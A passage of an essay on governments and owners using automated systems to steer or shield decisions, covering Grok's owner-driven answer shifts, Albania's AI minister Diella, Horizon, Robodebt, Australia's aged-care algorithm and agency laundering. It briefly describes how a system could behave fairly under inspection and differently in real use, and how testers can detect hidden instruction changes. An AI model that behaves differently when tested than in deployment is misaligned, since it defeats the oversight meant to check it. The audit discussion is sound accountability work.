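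Some changes followed Musk's complaints. On 10 July Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version answered that the biggest threat was low fertility rates, which is one of Musk's concerns. The New York Times described this exchange in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) and tested successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions written by researchers at the University of Chicago. By 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

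The leftward shifts suggest that an owner can push a model in a general direction without controlling each answer. Cleomenes had more precise control over Periallus, because he needed only one word from her. The tests show that outsiders can measure a change in a public chatbot without the company's help, but not what Musk or his staff intended by each edit.

Like Delphi, xAI blamed individuals or faulty components and kept its customers. On 14 July, six days after the antisemitic posts, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI.

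### One answer or millions

A corrupt priestess can mislead only the people who consult her, and Delphi's few consultation days kept their number small. But if a chatbot answers a million questions a day and a new instruction distorts 1 per cent of the answers, it gives 10,000 distorted answers on the first day. The people who receive them may never meet, and each may think the answer responds only to their own question.

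The same scale makes some changes easy to detect. If a tester asks 300 questions chosen at random, the chance that at least one falls within the distorted 1 per cent is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

or 95 per cent. She also has to recognise the distorted answer, so she needs a record of how the system answered the same questions before. As language models vary their wording anyway, she should ask each question several times both before and after the change. Nobody could have asked Periallus about Demaratus 300 times.

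Random testing is a poor way to find a narrow change. If the instruction affects only bids from one firm, which make up one request in 100,000, then 300 random questions have a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. She would need about 300,000 questions to get back to 95 per cent. But if she suspects that firm, she can submit pairs of bids that are identical except for the name and swap their order at random. A fair system should prefer each name about half the time, so it would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the suspected firm in all of 20 pairs.

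Testing an AI system works only if the tester examines the version that people actually use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An official could likewise give an AI system fair instructions when inspectors test it and different ones when it ranks real tenders. Grok was relatively easy to test because anyone could ask it questions under ordinary conditions. A ministry's ranking system might be open only to the ministry's own staff and contractors, who are also best placed to alter it.

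### What Diella has decided

It is unclear whether Diella, Albania's AI minister, has made any tender decisions that could be tested. When Edi Rama announced the appointment in September 2025, Diella was meant to assess each bid independently and objectively, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). But Article 3 of the presidential decree that reappointed Rama as prime minister also gave him direct responsibility for Diella, so the supposedly independent judge of the government's contracts answered to the head of that government. Critics noted in Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) that the government had offered no details about human oversight or safeguards against manipulating the system.

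Most of Diella's documented work is clerical. In a video message on 17 November 2026, its avatar claimed that it had handled more than 3 million interactions and helped issue over 160,000 officially sealed documents, according to JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026). These came from its original job on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The latest version lets people describe what they need in ordinary language, then opens the right service and helps prepare the document. This may well save time and remove chances for petty bribery, but it does not involve awarding road contracts.

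Experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations give Diella more credit, saying the AI minister has made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Jakes cites them in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a translated New York Times article from January 2026. But the article describes summarising and assessing bids as something Diella would soon be able to do, and adds that nobody can measure Diella's effect on corruption. That fits the doubts of the IT expert whom Shehu quoted a month later. The Council experts' claim is hard to accept without an example of a tender that Diella judged.

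The government's plans also suggest that the work lies ahead. At the November presentation, Rama said Albania was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency. A central purchasing body will run tenders for ministries. Each firm will have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers through Diella, so it won't have to collect paperwork. Artificial intelligence will help analyse risks and draft tender documents. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella.

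The starting date is unclear. A 7 October headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reports the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying that procurement would begin using AI "within autumn". The government's own undated account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as autumn of the following year.

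According to the press service's account of the November presentation, technology will support every stage while decisions remain human. In the same speech, Rama said that Diella would supervise technical specifications, price limits, and the examination and evaluation of bids. Both statements could be true if Diella checks the work and an official decides. But if Diella produces the ranking and a busy official signs it, the official will have formal authority while whoever configures Diella has much of the real authority. The promise of incorruptible tenders also becomes harder to keep, because bidders can still bribe the people who make the decisions. Even if the machine decided alone, people could still change its instructions.

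### The case against AKSHI's leaders

The agency AKSHI built and oversees Diella, and it also runs e-Albania. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that a court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest in December 2025, and that prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged its tenders. The investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated prices and used threats and violence against competitors. IntelliNews also reports allegations of kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes.

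None of this had led to a conviction by late August 2026. House arrest before trial is a precaution and does not establish guilt. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. None of the reported charges concerns Diella's answers. Jakes also quotes a law expert who says the government has not interfered with the investigation, which counts against the idea that Diella is simply a cover for corruption.

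The allegations still affect how far anyone should trust Diella with tenders. If they are true, the people in charge of the system were willing to rig a competition. They could have had someone change Diella's instructions, or given the contract for maintaining it to a company they controlled. Some of the agency's contracts were state secrets, so outsiders would have had little chance of noticing either.

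In November, Rama defended Albania's record with figures that Diella, who became a minister in September 2025, could hardly have influenced. Contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. In 2025 only 23 per cent of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. The figures may miss the kind of fraud alleged at AKSHI, because a tender with one real bidder and two sham ones counts as competitive. Prosecutors in the AKSHI case accuse three businessmen of helping the group through fictitious invoices and sham participation in tenders.

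Even an unaltered AI system could not solve this problem alone. Prosecutors allege that the group forced firms to withdraw complaints that might have changed the ranking of bids, and suspect that it had one entrepreneur kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals. Such a system would rank the remaining bids, and its ranking would stand because the firms with reason to challenge it were too frightened.

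## Making the output hard to contest

A ruler can stop people from disputing a decision without crude threats of the kind alleged in Albania, by making an oracle's answer final. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who worked among the Azande of central Africa between 1926 and 1930, described such a system in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). To find out whether a neighbour had bewitched him, a man fed poison to a chicken and asked the oracle, called *benge*, to kill the bird if the answer was yes. Householders with poison and chickens could do this privately. In serious cases, such as a death that relatives wanted to avenge, the answer from the ruler's own oracle was final.

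In *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)*, Braak (2024) writes that before colonial rule, Azande kings or their deputies judged cases that people had investigated by oracle. A king whose oracle was final could therefore decide a case while seeming only to announce the oracle's answer. Braak notes that critics think Evans-Pritchard made Zande life look too orderly, so real disputes may have ended less neatly.

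Finality can also benefit the people who accept it. *Oracles* (Leeson, 2014) makes this argument about petty quarrels between Zande neighbours, which no court would hear. In its model, two neighbours have offended each other, and each can apologise or refuse. If only one apologises, he gets 0 points and the other gets 10. If both apologise, each gets 5. If both refuse, they fight and each loses 5. Neighbours who cannot coordinate will each refuse half the time, so they fight over a quarter of their quarrels and average 2.5 points each. If they obey an oracle that picks one of them at random to apologise, they never fight and average 5 points each. The one told to apologise gets 0, but he would lose 5 by refusing, so he has no reason to disobey.

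The Azande also had a good safeguard against poison that was too strong or too weak. They tested two chickens, reversed the question for the second, and accepted the verdict only if one bird died and the other lived. If the poison kills 80 per cent of chickens, the chance that the first dies and the second lives is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent, and so is the chance of the opposite. Both verdicts are therefore equally likely, and the other 68 per cent of trials do not count. An operator could still cheat by changing the dose between birds, but witnesses sat a few feet away.

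Leeson's model also shows how much unfairness people might tolerate. A neighbour who averages 2.5 points without the oracle does no worse by obeying one that favours him in only a quarter of his quarrels. Someone who could rig the oracle might therefore let a friend win three quarters of the time and still have both neighbours obey.

Leeson limits his theory to private quarrels and leaves out rulers' official use of oracles. His argument for finality is much weaker when one side in the dispute also runs the oracle. In each of the modern cases that follow, a public body was in that position because it relied on its own system to claim money or limit support.

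### Presuming that the machine is right

In 1999 the UK's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office made them repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. A subpostmaster who thought the figure was wrong could phone a helpline, but the software had no option to dispute it. She had to pay, or accept the amount as a debt, before she could start the next accounting period.

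The law also made the figure hard to dispute. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical and believed that most computer errors were obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters could challenge that presumption in principle, but Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults, and the Post Office, which was prosecuting the subpostmasters, controlled which records they saw.

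Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was one of the few defendants to challenge Horizon directly at trial. The Post Office claimed that more than £74,000 was missing. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for data about errors and got little. Shortly before her trial in October 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault that had produced false balances at dozens of branches, and warned in a note of their meeting that it could affect court cases. The jury never heard about the fault. It convicted Misra of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. A Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the result would keep others off the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

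The Post Office often argued that Horizon handled huge numbers of transactions without trouble. That was true, but it was weak evidence that a particular shortfall was real. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the system gets 99.99 per cent of those 144,000 yearly balances right. It will still produce about 14 false balances a year. If another 14 subpostmasters are stealing, about half of the suspicious cases will involve innocent people.

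Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. In 2019, 555 claimants led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates won in the High Court. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. He compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to insisting that the earth was flat. The claimants succeeded partly because they obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over.

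In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024, which spared hundreds of people from having to appeal one by one. In July 2025 the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of the public inquiry's final report. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

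The presumption that had helped to produce the quashed convictions still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it. The Ministry did not want prosecutors to have to prove the reliability of every text message or breathalyser reading. But a court could treat such routine material differently from a disputed balance produced by complex software, and could at least require the system's owner to hand over its fault records.

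Officials can treat software as proof even without help from the law. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) describes a case in Tasmania, Australia, where the planning minister supported a luxury hotel based on the company's claims about jobs. When the state's Treasury questioned those claims, other officials replied that they had judged the numbers reasonable after using Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. It is unclear how Copilot could have checked the numbers, but citing it let the officials answer Treasury without any new evidence about jobs.

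### Reversing the burden of proof

The Court of Appeal also held that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". It had treated every shortfall as a real loss unless the subpostmaster could show otherwise. Australia's government did something similar to welfare recipients through the Robodebt scheme between 2015 and 2019.

The scheme compared the income people had declared to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only an annual figure. When someone did not supply better information, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

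An invented example, with simplified benefit rules, shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights, truthfully declares no income, and receives the full $550. She then finds a job and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in total. Averaged over the year, that is $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit should have been

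$550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $100

The agency therefore concludes that it overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and asks her to repay $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

Before Robodebt, agency staff often asked employers for the details of a person's pay. Robodebt left recipients to find those details themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier at firms that no longer existed. Anyone who ignored the agency's letter, did not receive it or could not find old payslips might get a debt based on their average income. The agency did not have to prove that they had earned the money in the fortnights in question, so it could raise far more debts with the same staff. It could also send debts to private collectors, take tax refunds and often add a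 10 per cent fee.

Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, and several tribunal members wrote that averaging could not prove a debt. These decisions were unpublished and did not bind the agency in other cases. The agency didn't appeal them to a higher level, where a public ruling might have stopped the scheme. So it could keep using the same method against other recipients until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, a local government employee, was unlawful.

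A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that later went to the cabinet still said no new legislation was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible, had failed to ask why the advice had changed and had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the finding. In 2018 an outside law firm also gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

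The government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. It cancelled the debts, refunded what people had paid, and settled a class action for a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the commission's evidence strengthened the claimants' case. A public service inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but most had left or retired and faced no financial penalty. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how the body had made it.

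### Removing the override

Robodebt still shapes how Australians see automated decisions. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). She was asking about the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines how much government-funded help older people receive at home. An assessor visits or phones an older person and enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm then assigns one of several funding levels. The Australian National Audit Office's *aged care single assessment system* calls it a "rules-based algorithm", so it is closer to a points formula than a chatbot.

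Since 1 November 2025, assessors have not been allowed to change that level, even if they think it is clearly wrong. They had expected to keep the power to override the system's output with their own judgment. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early official guidance had promised this. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the government had decided, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, to remove the override. The officials did not say who in government had made the decision.

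The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a release of internal emails and talking points, shows that on 31 October, the day before the new system began, officials planned to ring the organisations that employ assessors and tell them that they must accept the algorithm's result for continuing home support. The software still had an override button, but assessors could use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services. The department would monitor use of the button and raise any misuse through its contracts with the organisations. Its prepared answers also ruled out overrides for First Nations people, though assessors could use culturally appropriate tests when gathering answers for the assessment.

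Officials gave a legal reason for the change. The Aged Care Rules set the criteria for each funding level and left assessors no room to choose a different level. But the government had made those rules and could have written an exception into them. The second reason, given in the talking points, was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments and would treat similar people consistently.

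The 22,000 assessments came from a 2023 trial, and the consultants Taylor Fry reviewed the data. They mainly assessed the data as a basis for a system that would work alongside funding decisions, possibly with a person still making the final choice. They wrote that examining whether the system would work well enough to remove that person was outside their scope. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect funding. The department was therefore citing the trial to support a step that its reviewers had not assessed.

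The independent senator David Pocock asked the department what assessors decide if they cannot change the result. Julia Atkinson, one of its officials, replied that the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately described the person. Assessors can also write notes, which help them to draw up a support plan, but the algorithm does not use them. If an assessor writes that a man's wife, who does all the lifting, is about to have surgery, this will not affect his funding unless one of the fixed questions covers it.

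Rae defended the tool in March 2026, saying it was "doing a good job", and when a radio interviewer asked whether a human could override it, he replied, "An algorithm is just a process." His department told journalists that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" in the tool first. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* took this to mean that any mistake was the assessor's fault. The department did not go that far, but a senior official, Greg Pugh, told the Senate inquiry that the tool was "only as strong as the information entered into it". That overlooks the possibility, which Ryan raised, that the tool assigns the wrong funding level even when the answers entered are right. It also exposes assessors to blame for results they cannot change, which researchers call a moral crumple zone.

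Critics sometimes overstate how much is known about the algorithm's errors. Aged Care Insite argues that errors compound because the tool combines 11 separate clinical tests. If each test were right 95 per cent of the time, and the result depended on all 11 being right, the result would be correct only 57 per cent of the time (0.95¹¹). But assessors do not use every test on every person, and averaging several imperfect measurements can make a score more accurate. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare the algorithm's results with what people turned out to need, and Aged Care Insite says no such study exists.

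The review figures are also hard to interpret. Between November 2025 and early June 2026, people asked for 989 reviews, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year, according to Liao. The department had finished 606 of them. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215, and many of the rest had no legal standing. The 132 changed decisions make up 22 per cent of all finished reviews but 59 per cent of those that upheld or changed a decision. Neither figure measures the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are not typical and some decisions may have changed only because an assessor had entered a wrong answer.

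In June 2026 the government created a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, whose condition can worsen within weeks. It also let assessors correct mistakes in completed assessments, which previously required a formal review lasting up to 90 days. If a second assessment gives a different level, the assessor's manager chooses between the two, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). This helps when someone has ticked the wrong box, but if all the answers are right, the manager has no second result to choose. An assessor who thinks a client needs more help may then be tempted to exaggerate the client's answers until the algorithm produces a higher level. That might help the client, but it would corrupt the data the department uses to judge whether the algorithm is working.

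The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, had opened an investigation in April. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October and summarised in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt commission, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing the rules behind them, and one on having a body to audit them. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or how often they were wrong.

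The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". In an internal email a year earlier, an official had written that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box. The official acknowledged in the same email that the published rules left out the equations for "compounding factors", which adjust a person's level when their needs are unusually complex. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the department can see how the formula works but an applicant cannot repeat the calculation without those equations. The department published more information on 6 October 2026, though the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether it was enough for outsiders to reproduce a result.

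The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department merely noted the recommendation. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee also called for a law to restore the override in late November. The opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill to do so. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

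### Withholding the reasons

People with a right to appeal may be unable to use it because nobody has told them what to appeal against. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for signs of benefit fraud. One of its methods resembled Robodebt's. It spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so someone who lost a job mid-quarter could seem to have worked while claiming.

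MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using. If they did not answer within about ten days, or gave certain answers, the system automatically recorded fraud. The notice accused them of deliberately misleading the agency but did not explain the basis for the accusation. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their money, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

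The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings of fraud that MiDAS had made without any human involvement, and reversed 93 per cent of them. This is stronger evidence of error than the Australian review figures, because Michigan re-examined a whole class of cases, not just those in which people complained. In a federal case in 2017, the state agreed to stop such automatic findings. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process. The state settled with them for $20 million.

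In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of care a disabled person could receive at home. In 2016 the state began using a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. The state cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Her assessor could not explain why, and the notices the state sent to people like her did not either.

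Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued and obtained details of the formula. Scrutiny in court revealed that the state's software mishandled cerebral palsy, so some people had received fewer hours than the formula allowed. A federal judge found the notices inadequate in 2016. In 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula because officials had adopted it without properly telling the public and inviting comments. The ruling did not bar other algorithms, and the state later introduced one.

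The Arkansas case also shows an advantage of formulas over human judgment. Nobody could have examined a nurse's judgment line by line and found the error about cerebral palsy, but once De Liban had the formula, he could show that it was wrong for everyone with that condition. Officials give up this advantage if they keep the formula secret.

### A current challenge in South Africa

South Africa's highest courts may soon decide how far a government can rely on automated checks when millions of people apply for help. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in 2020 as a temporary pandemic payment and is now worth R370 a month. People must apply online, and the social security agency then checks their bank accounts and government databases every month to see whether their income exceeds R624.

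Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, after the government changed the rules, and has since risen to more than 8 million. The automated checks cannot explain all of the fall, because the government had also lowered the income limit. But they did treat any bank deposit as income, so a woman who received a loan, or held money for her sister, could lose her grant for that month.

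In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and not to count one-off gifts as income. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the challengers' argument that the databases had an error rate of 33 per cent and that the authorities rejected 99 per cent of appeals. If the checks had wrongly excluded a third of those who appealed, about 33 appeals in 100 should have succeeded, rather than one. The two figures may not describe the same group of people, but a gap this large suggests that appeals were not correcting many of the errors.

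The government's lawyers acknowledged that outdated records could exclude people wrongly, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. They also argued that, with about 15 million people on the system, requiring human involvement would cause "administrative paralysis", according to Damons (2026) in *South Africa*. One judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office. The government also warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. That estimate covers a larger grant and a higher income limit, so it doesn't measure the cost of letting people apply in person or show a clerk that a deposit was a loan. The court had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

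### The case for uniform rules

Officials have real reasons for wanting to limit human discretion. Pugh told the Australian Senate that, under the old system, people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages were approved at the highest level, but in some places up to 60 per cent were. People had also accumulated $4 billion in unspent funds, which suggests that some had more than they needed while others were waiting. An override could bring these differences back, and confident or well-connected families might be best at persuading an assessor to use it.

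Differences in need could explain part of the gap between regions, but probably not all of it. A formula would reduce the rest, but it could still assign people the wrong level of support. Suppose a woman needs level 4 support, and one assessor would put her on level 3 and another on level 5. A formula that puts her and everyone like her on level 3 would be consistent, but it would underfund them all. The assessors' mistakes might roughly cancel out over thousands of people, whereas the formula's mistake would not.

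Letting assessors override results improves decisions only if they correct more results than they make worse. The department could test this by recording overrides, having experts examine a random sample and checking whether the overrides favoured some groups over others. Its officials could not tell the Senate how often assessors had challenged a result, so they had little basis for claiming that assessors would make decisions worse.

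Savings are also less certain than they look. The Royal Commission calculated that Robodebt cost the Australian government about A$565 million more than it saved, even before the 2025 settlement. Governments can easily count the staff they no longer need, but a wrongful decision may cost them nothing until someone goes to court years later. Burdens on the public, such as the days a former employee spends looking for old payslips, may never appear in a budget.

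These failures do not show that uniform rules usually fail, because courts and inquiries examine systems that have gone badly wrong, rather than those that work. But officials can keep decisions consistent and costs low without blocking challenges in the ways these bodies did. A government can apply one formula to everyone and still publish it, give reasons, prove its own claims and let people correct a result that is plainly wrong. The South African argument about paralysis applies mainly to having a human decide every case, which costs much more than having one decide only disputed cases.

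### Saving money, avoiding embarrassment and entrenching power

A public body that blocks challenges may be trying to cut spending rather than to make its power permanent. Robodebt began as a way to save money. In the South African case, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports a finding that the grant system's design had an "ulterior purpose" to exclude people. Even this finding, the most sinister-sounding in the case, is consistent with wanting to spend less. Excluding poor people from a grant can be a serious abuse without helping anyone stay in office.

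Embarrassment explains more of what happened later. The Post Office kept defending Horizon when each new admission of error would have cast doubt on hundreds of earlier convictions. When Robodebt was criticised in early 2017, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, had his office give journalists details about recipients who had complained in public. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power. It was an attempt to discourage criticism and went further than saving money required, but there is little sign that Tudge wanted more than to protect the scheme and the government's reputation.

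Blocking challenges can entrench power even when nobody intends it to. The Post Office investigated, prosecuted and collected money from its own subpostmasters for well over a decade, and each conviction made the next defendant's doubts about Horizon look less plausible. Removing the override in Australia shifted authority from assessors around the country to the few officials who set the formula. Assessors can no longer correct a level that is too low, and a future government could reduce support for thousands of people by changing one number, without needing any assessor to agree.

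In all these cases, opponents could still use courts, elections and the press, and they eventually forced changes or at least an official investigation. The danger would be greater if a government used the same methods on decisions that affect those checks, such as who may vote, stand for office or become a judge. For example, an election agency could remove people from the electoral roll because a system flagged them as ineligible, give no reasons, and make each of them prove their eligibility before polling day. A court might restore their names a year later, but by then the winners would be in office and might be choosing the judges who hear the next case.

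## Blaming the machine, and whether the public accepts it

When a court or an inquiry shows that a decision was wrong, the official who made it may try to blame an AI system. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) call this agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, and compare it to criminals mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business.

Their main example involves no computer. The head of a university department wants to drop a subject and has the power to do so, but she doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee of people who she knows want the subject gone. When its teachers complain, she says that it was the committee's decision. On this account, someone launders her agency if she meets five conditions:

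- She is morally responsible for the matter.
- She makes sure that something else, such as a committee or a piece of software, helps to cause the result.
- She says or implies that it has qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
- This obscures how much of the result she caused herself.
- She therefore fails to account properly for what happened.

Dropping the subject may have been the right decision. According to Rubel and his co-authors, she acts wrongly because she stops her colleagues from asking for her reasons. She owes them an explanation of why she wanted the subject gone, but they think she owes them one for setting up a committee. If she had set up the same committee because she believed in running the department democratically, she would not be laundering anything, even if she could guess how it would vote.

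Software can take the committee's place. The ride-hailing company Uber designed a system that raises fares when demand is high, and used forecasts of these higher fares to get drivers onto the road. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering. They don't count Uber's messages telling drivers that they are close to their earnings goal, because Uber is openly encouraging them to keep driving.

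The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A company that was careless about its software still launders its agency if it points to the software when people ask for an explanation. This makes the concept easier to apply, since outsiders rarely know what someone intended, but it also puts a clumsy press officer in the same category as someone who deceives deliberately.

### The moral crumple zone

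Blame can also move from a machine to a person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator often takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because blaming the operator protects the system and the people who designed and run it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

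Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the designers had given them misleading instruments, and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

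The same thing may have happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Police said she had been streaming a television show, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had relied on one person to monitor a car that seldom required her to intervene, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

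Laundering, which shifts blame from a person to a machine, can protect the people in charge. So can a crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine's error. A minister can use both by saying that the software produced the wrong ranking and that a clerk should have noticed. Australia's aged care assessors, like the clerk, could be blamed for missing the software's error.

### Three attempts to blame software

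In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. For A-levels, which decide university places in England, teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then set grades using an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, its best physics pupil was unlikely to get one. When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Four days later, after protests, the government switched to the teachers' grades.

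On 26 August Johnson told pupils in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, according to PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020). The algorithm had done roughly what the government asked for, because the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual in March to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years. The word "mutant" suggests instead that it had changed by itself. Johnson had vouched for the results when they came out and blamed the algorithm only after they became an embarrassment, and he didn't explain his government's choice in either statement.

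The head of a teaching union called the excuse "brazen", and Labour accused Johnson of dodging responsibility, as The Canary reported. But officials lost their jobs, while Williamson kept his for another year. Ofqual's chief, Sally Collier, resigned, though Williamson denied forcing her out, according to The London Economic. Johnson removed the education department's top civil servant, Jonathan Slater.

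Stanford's hospital had a similar embarrassment that December, when it allocated its first 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine. The list included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors still in training), many of whom were treating Covid patients, but it included some senior staff who worked from home. A manager told protesting doctors that the hospital's "very complex algorithm" had not worked. It was really a short formula that gave points for things such as age and the infection rate in a person's job and department. Residents scored badly because they are young and move between departments. Staff had chosen every element, and anyone who checked the list before publishing it could have seen who was missing. The hospital apologised and changed the plan.

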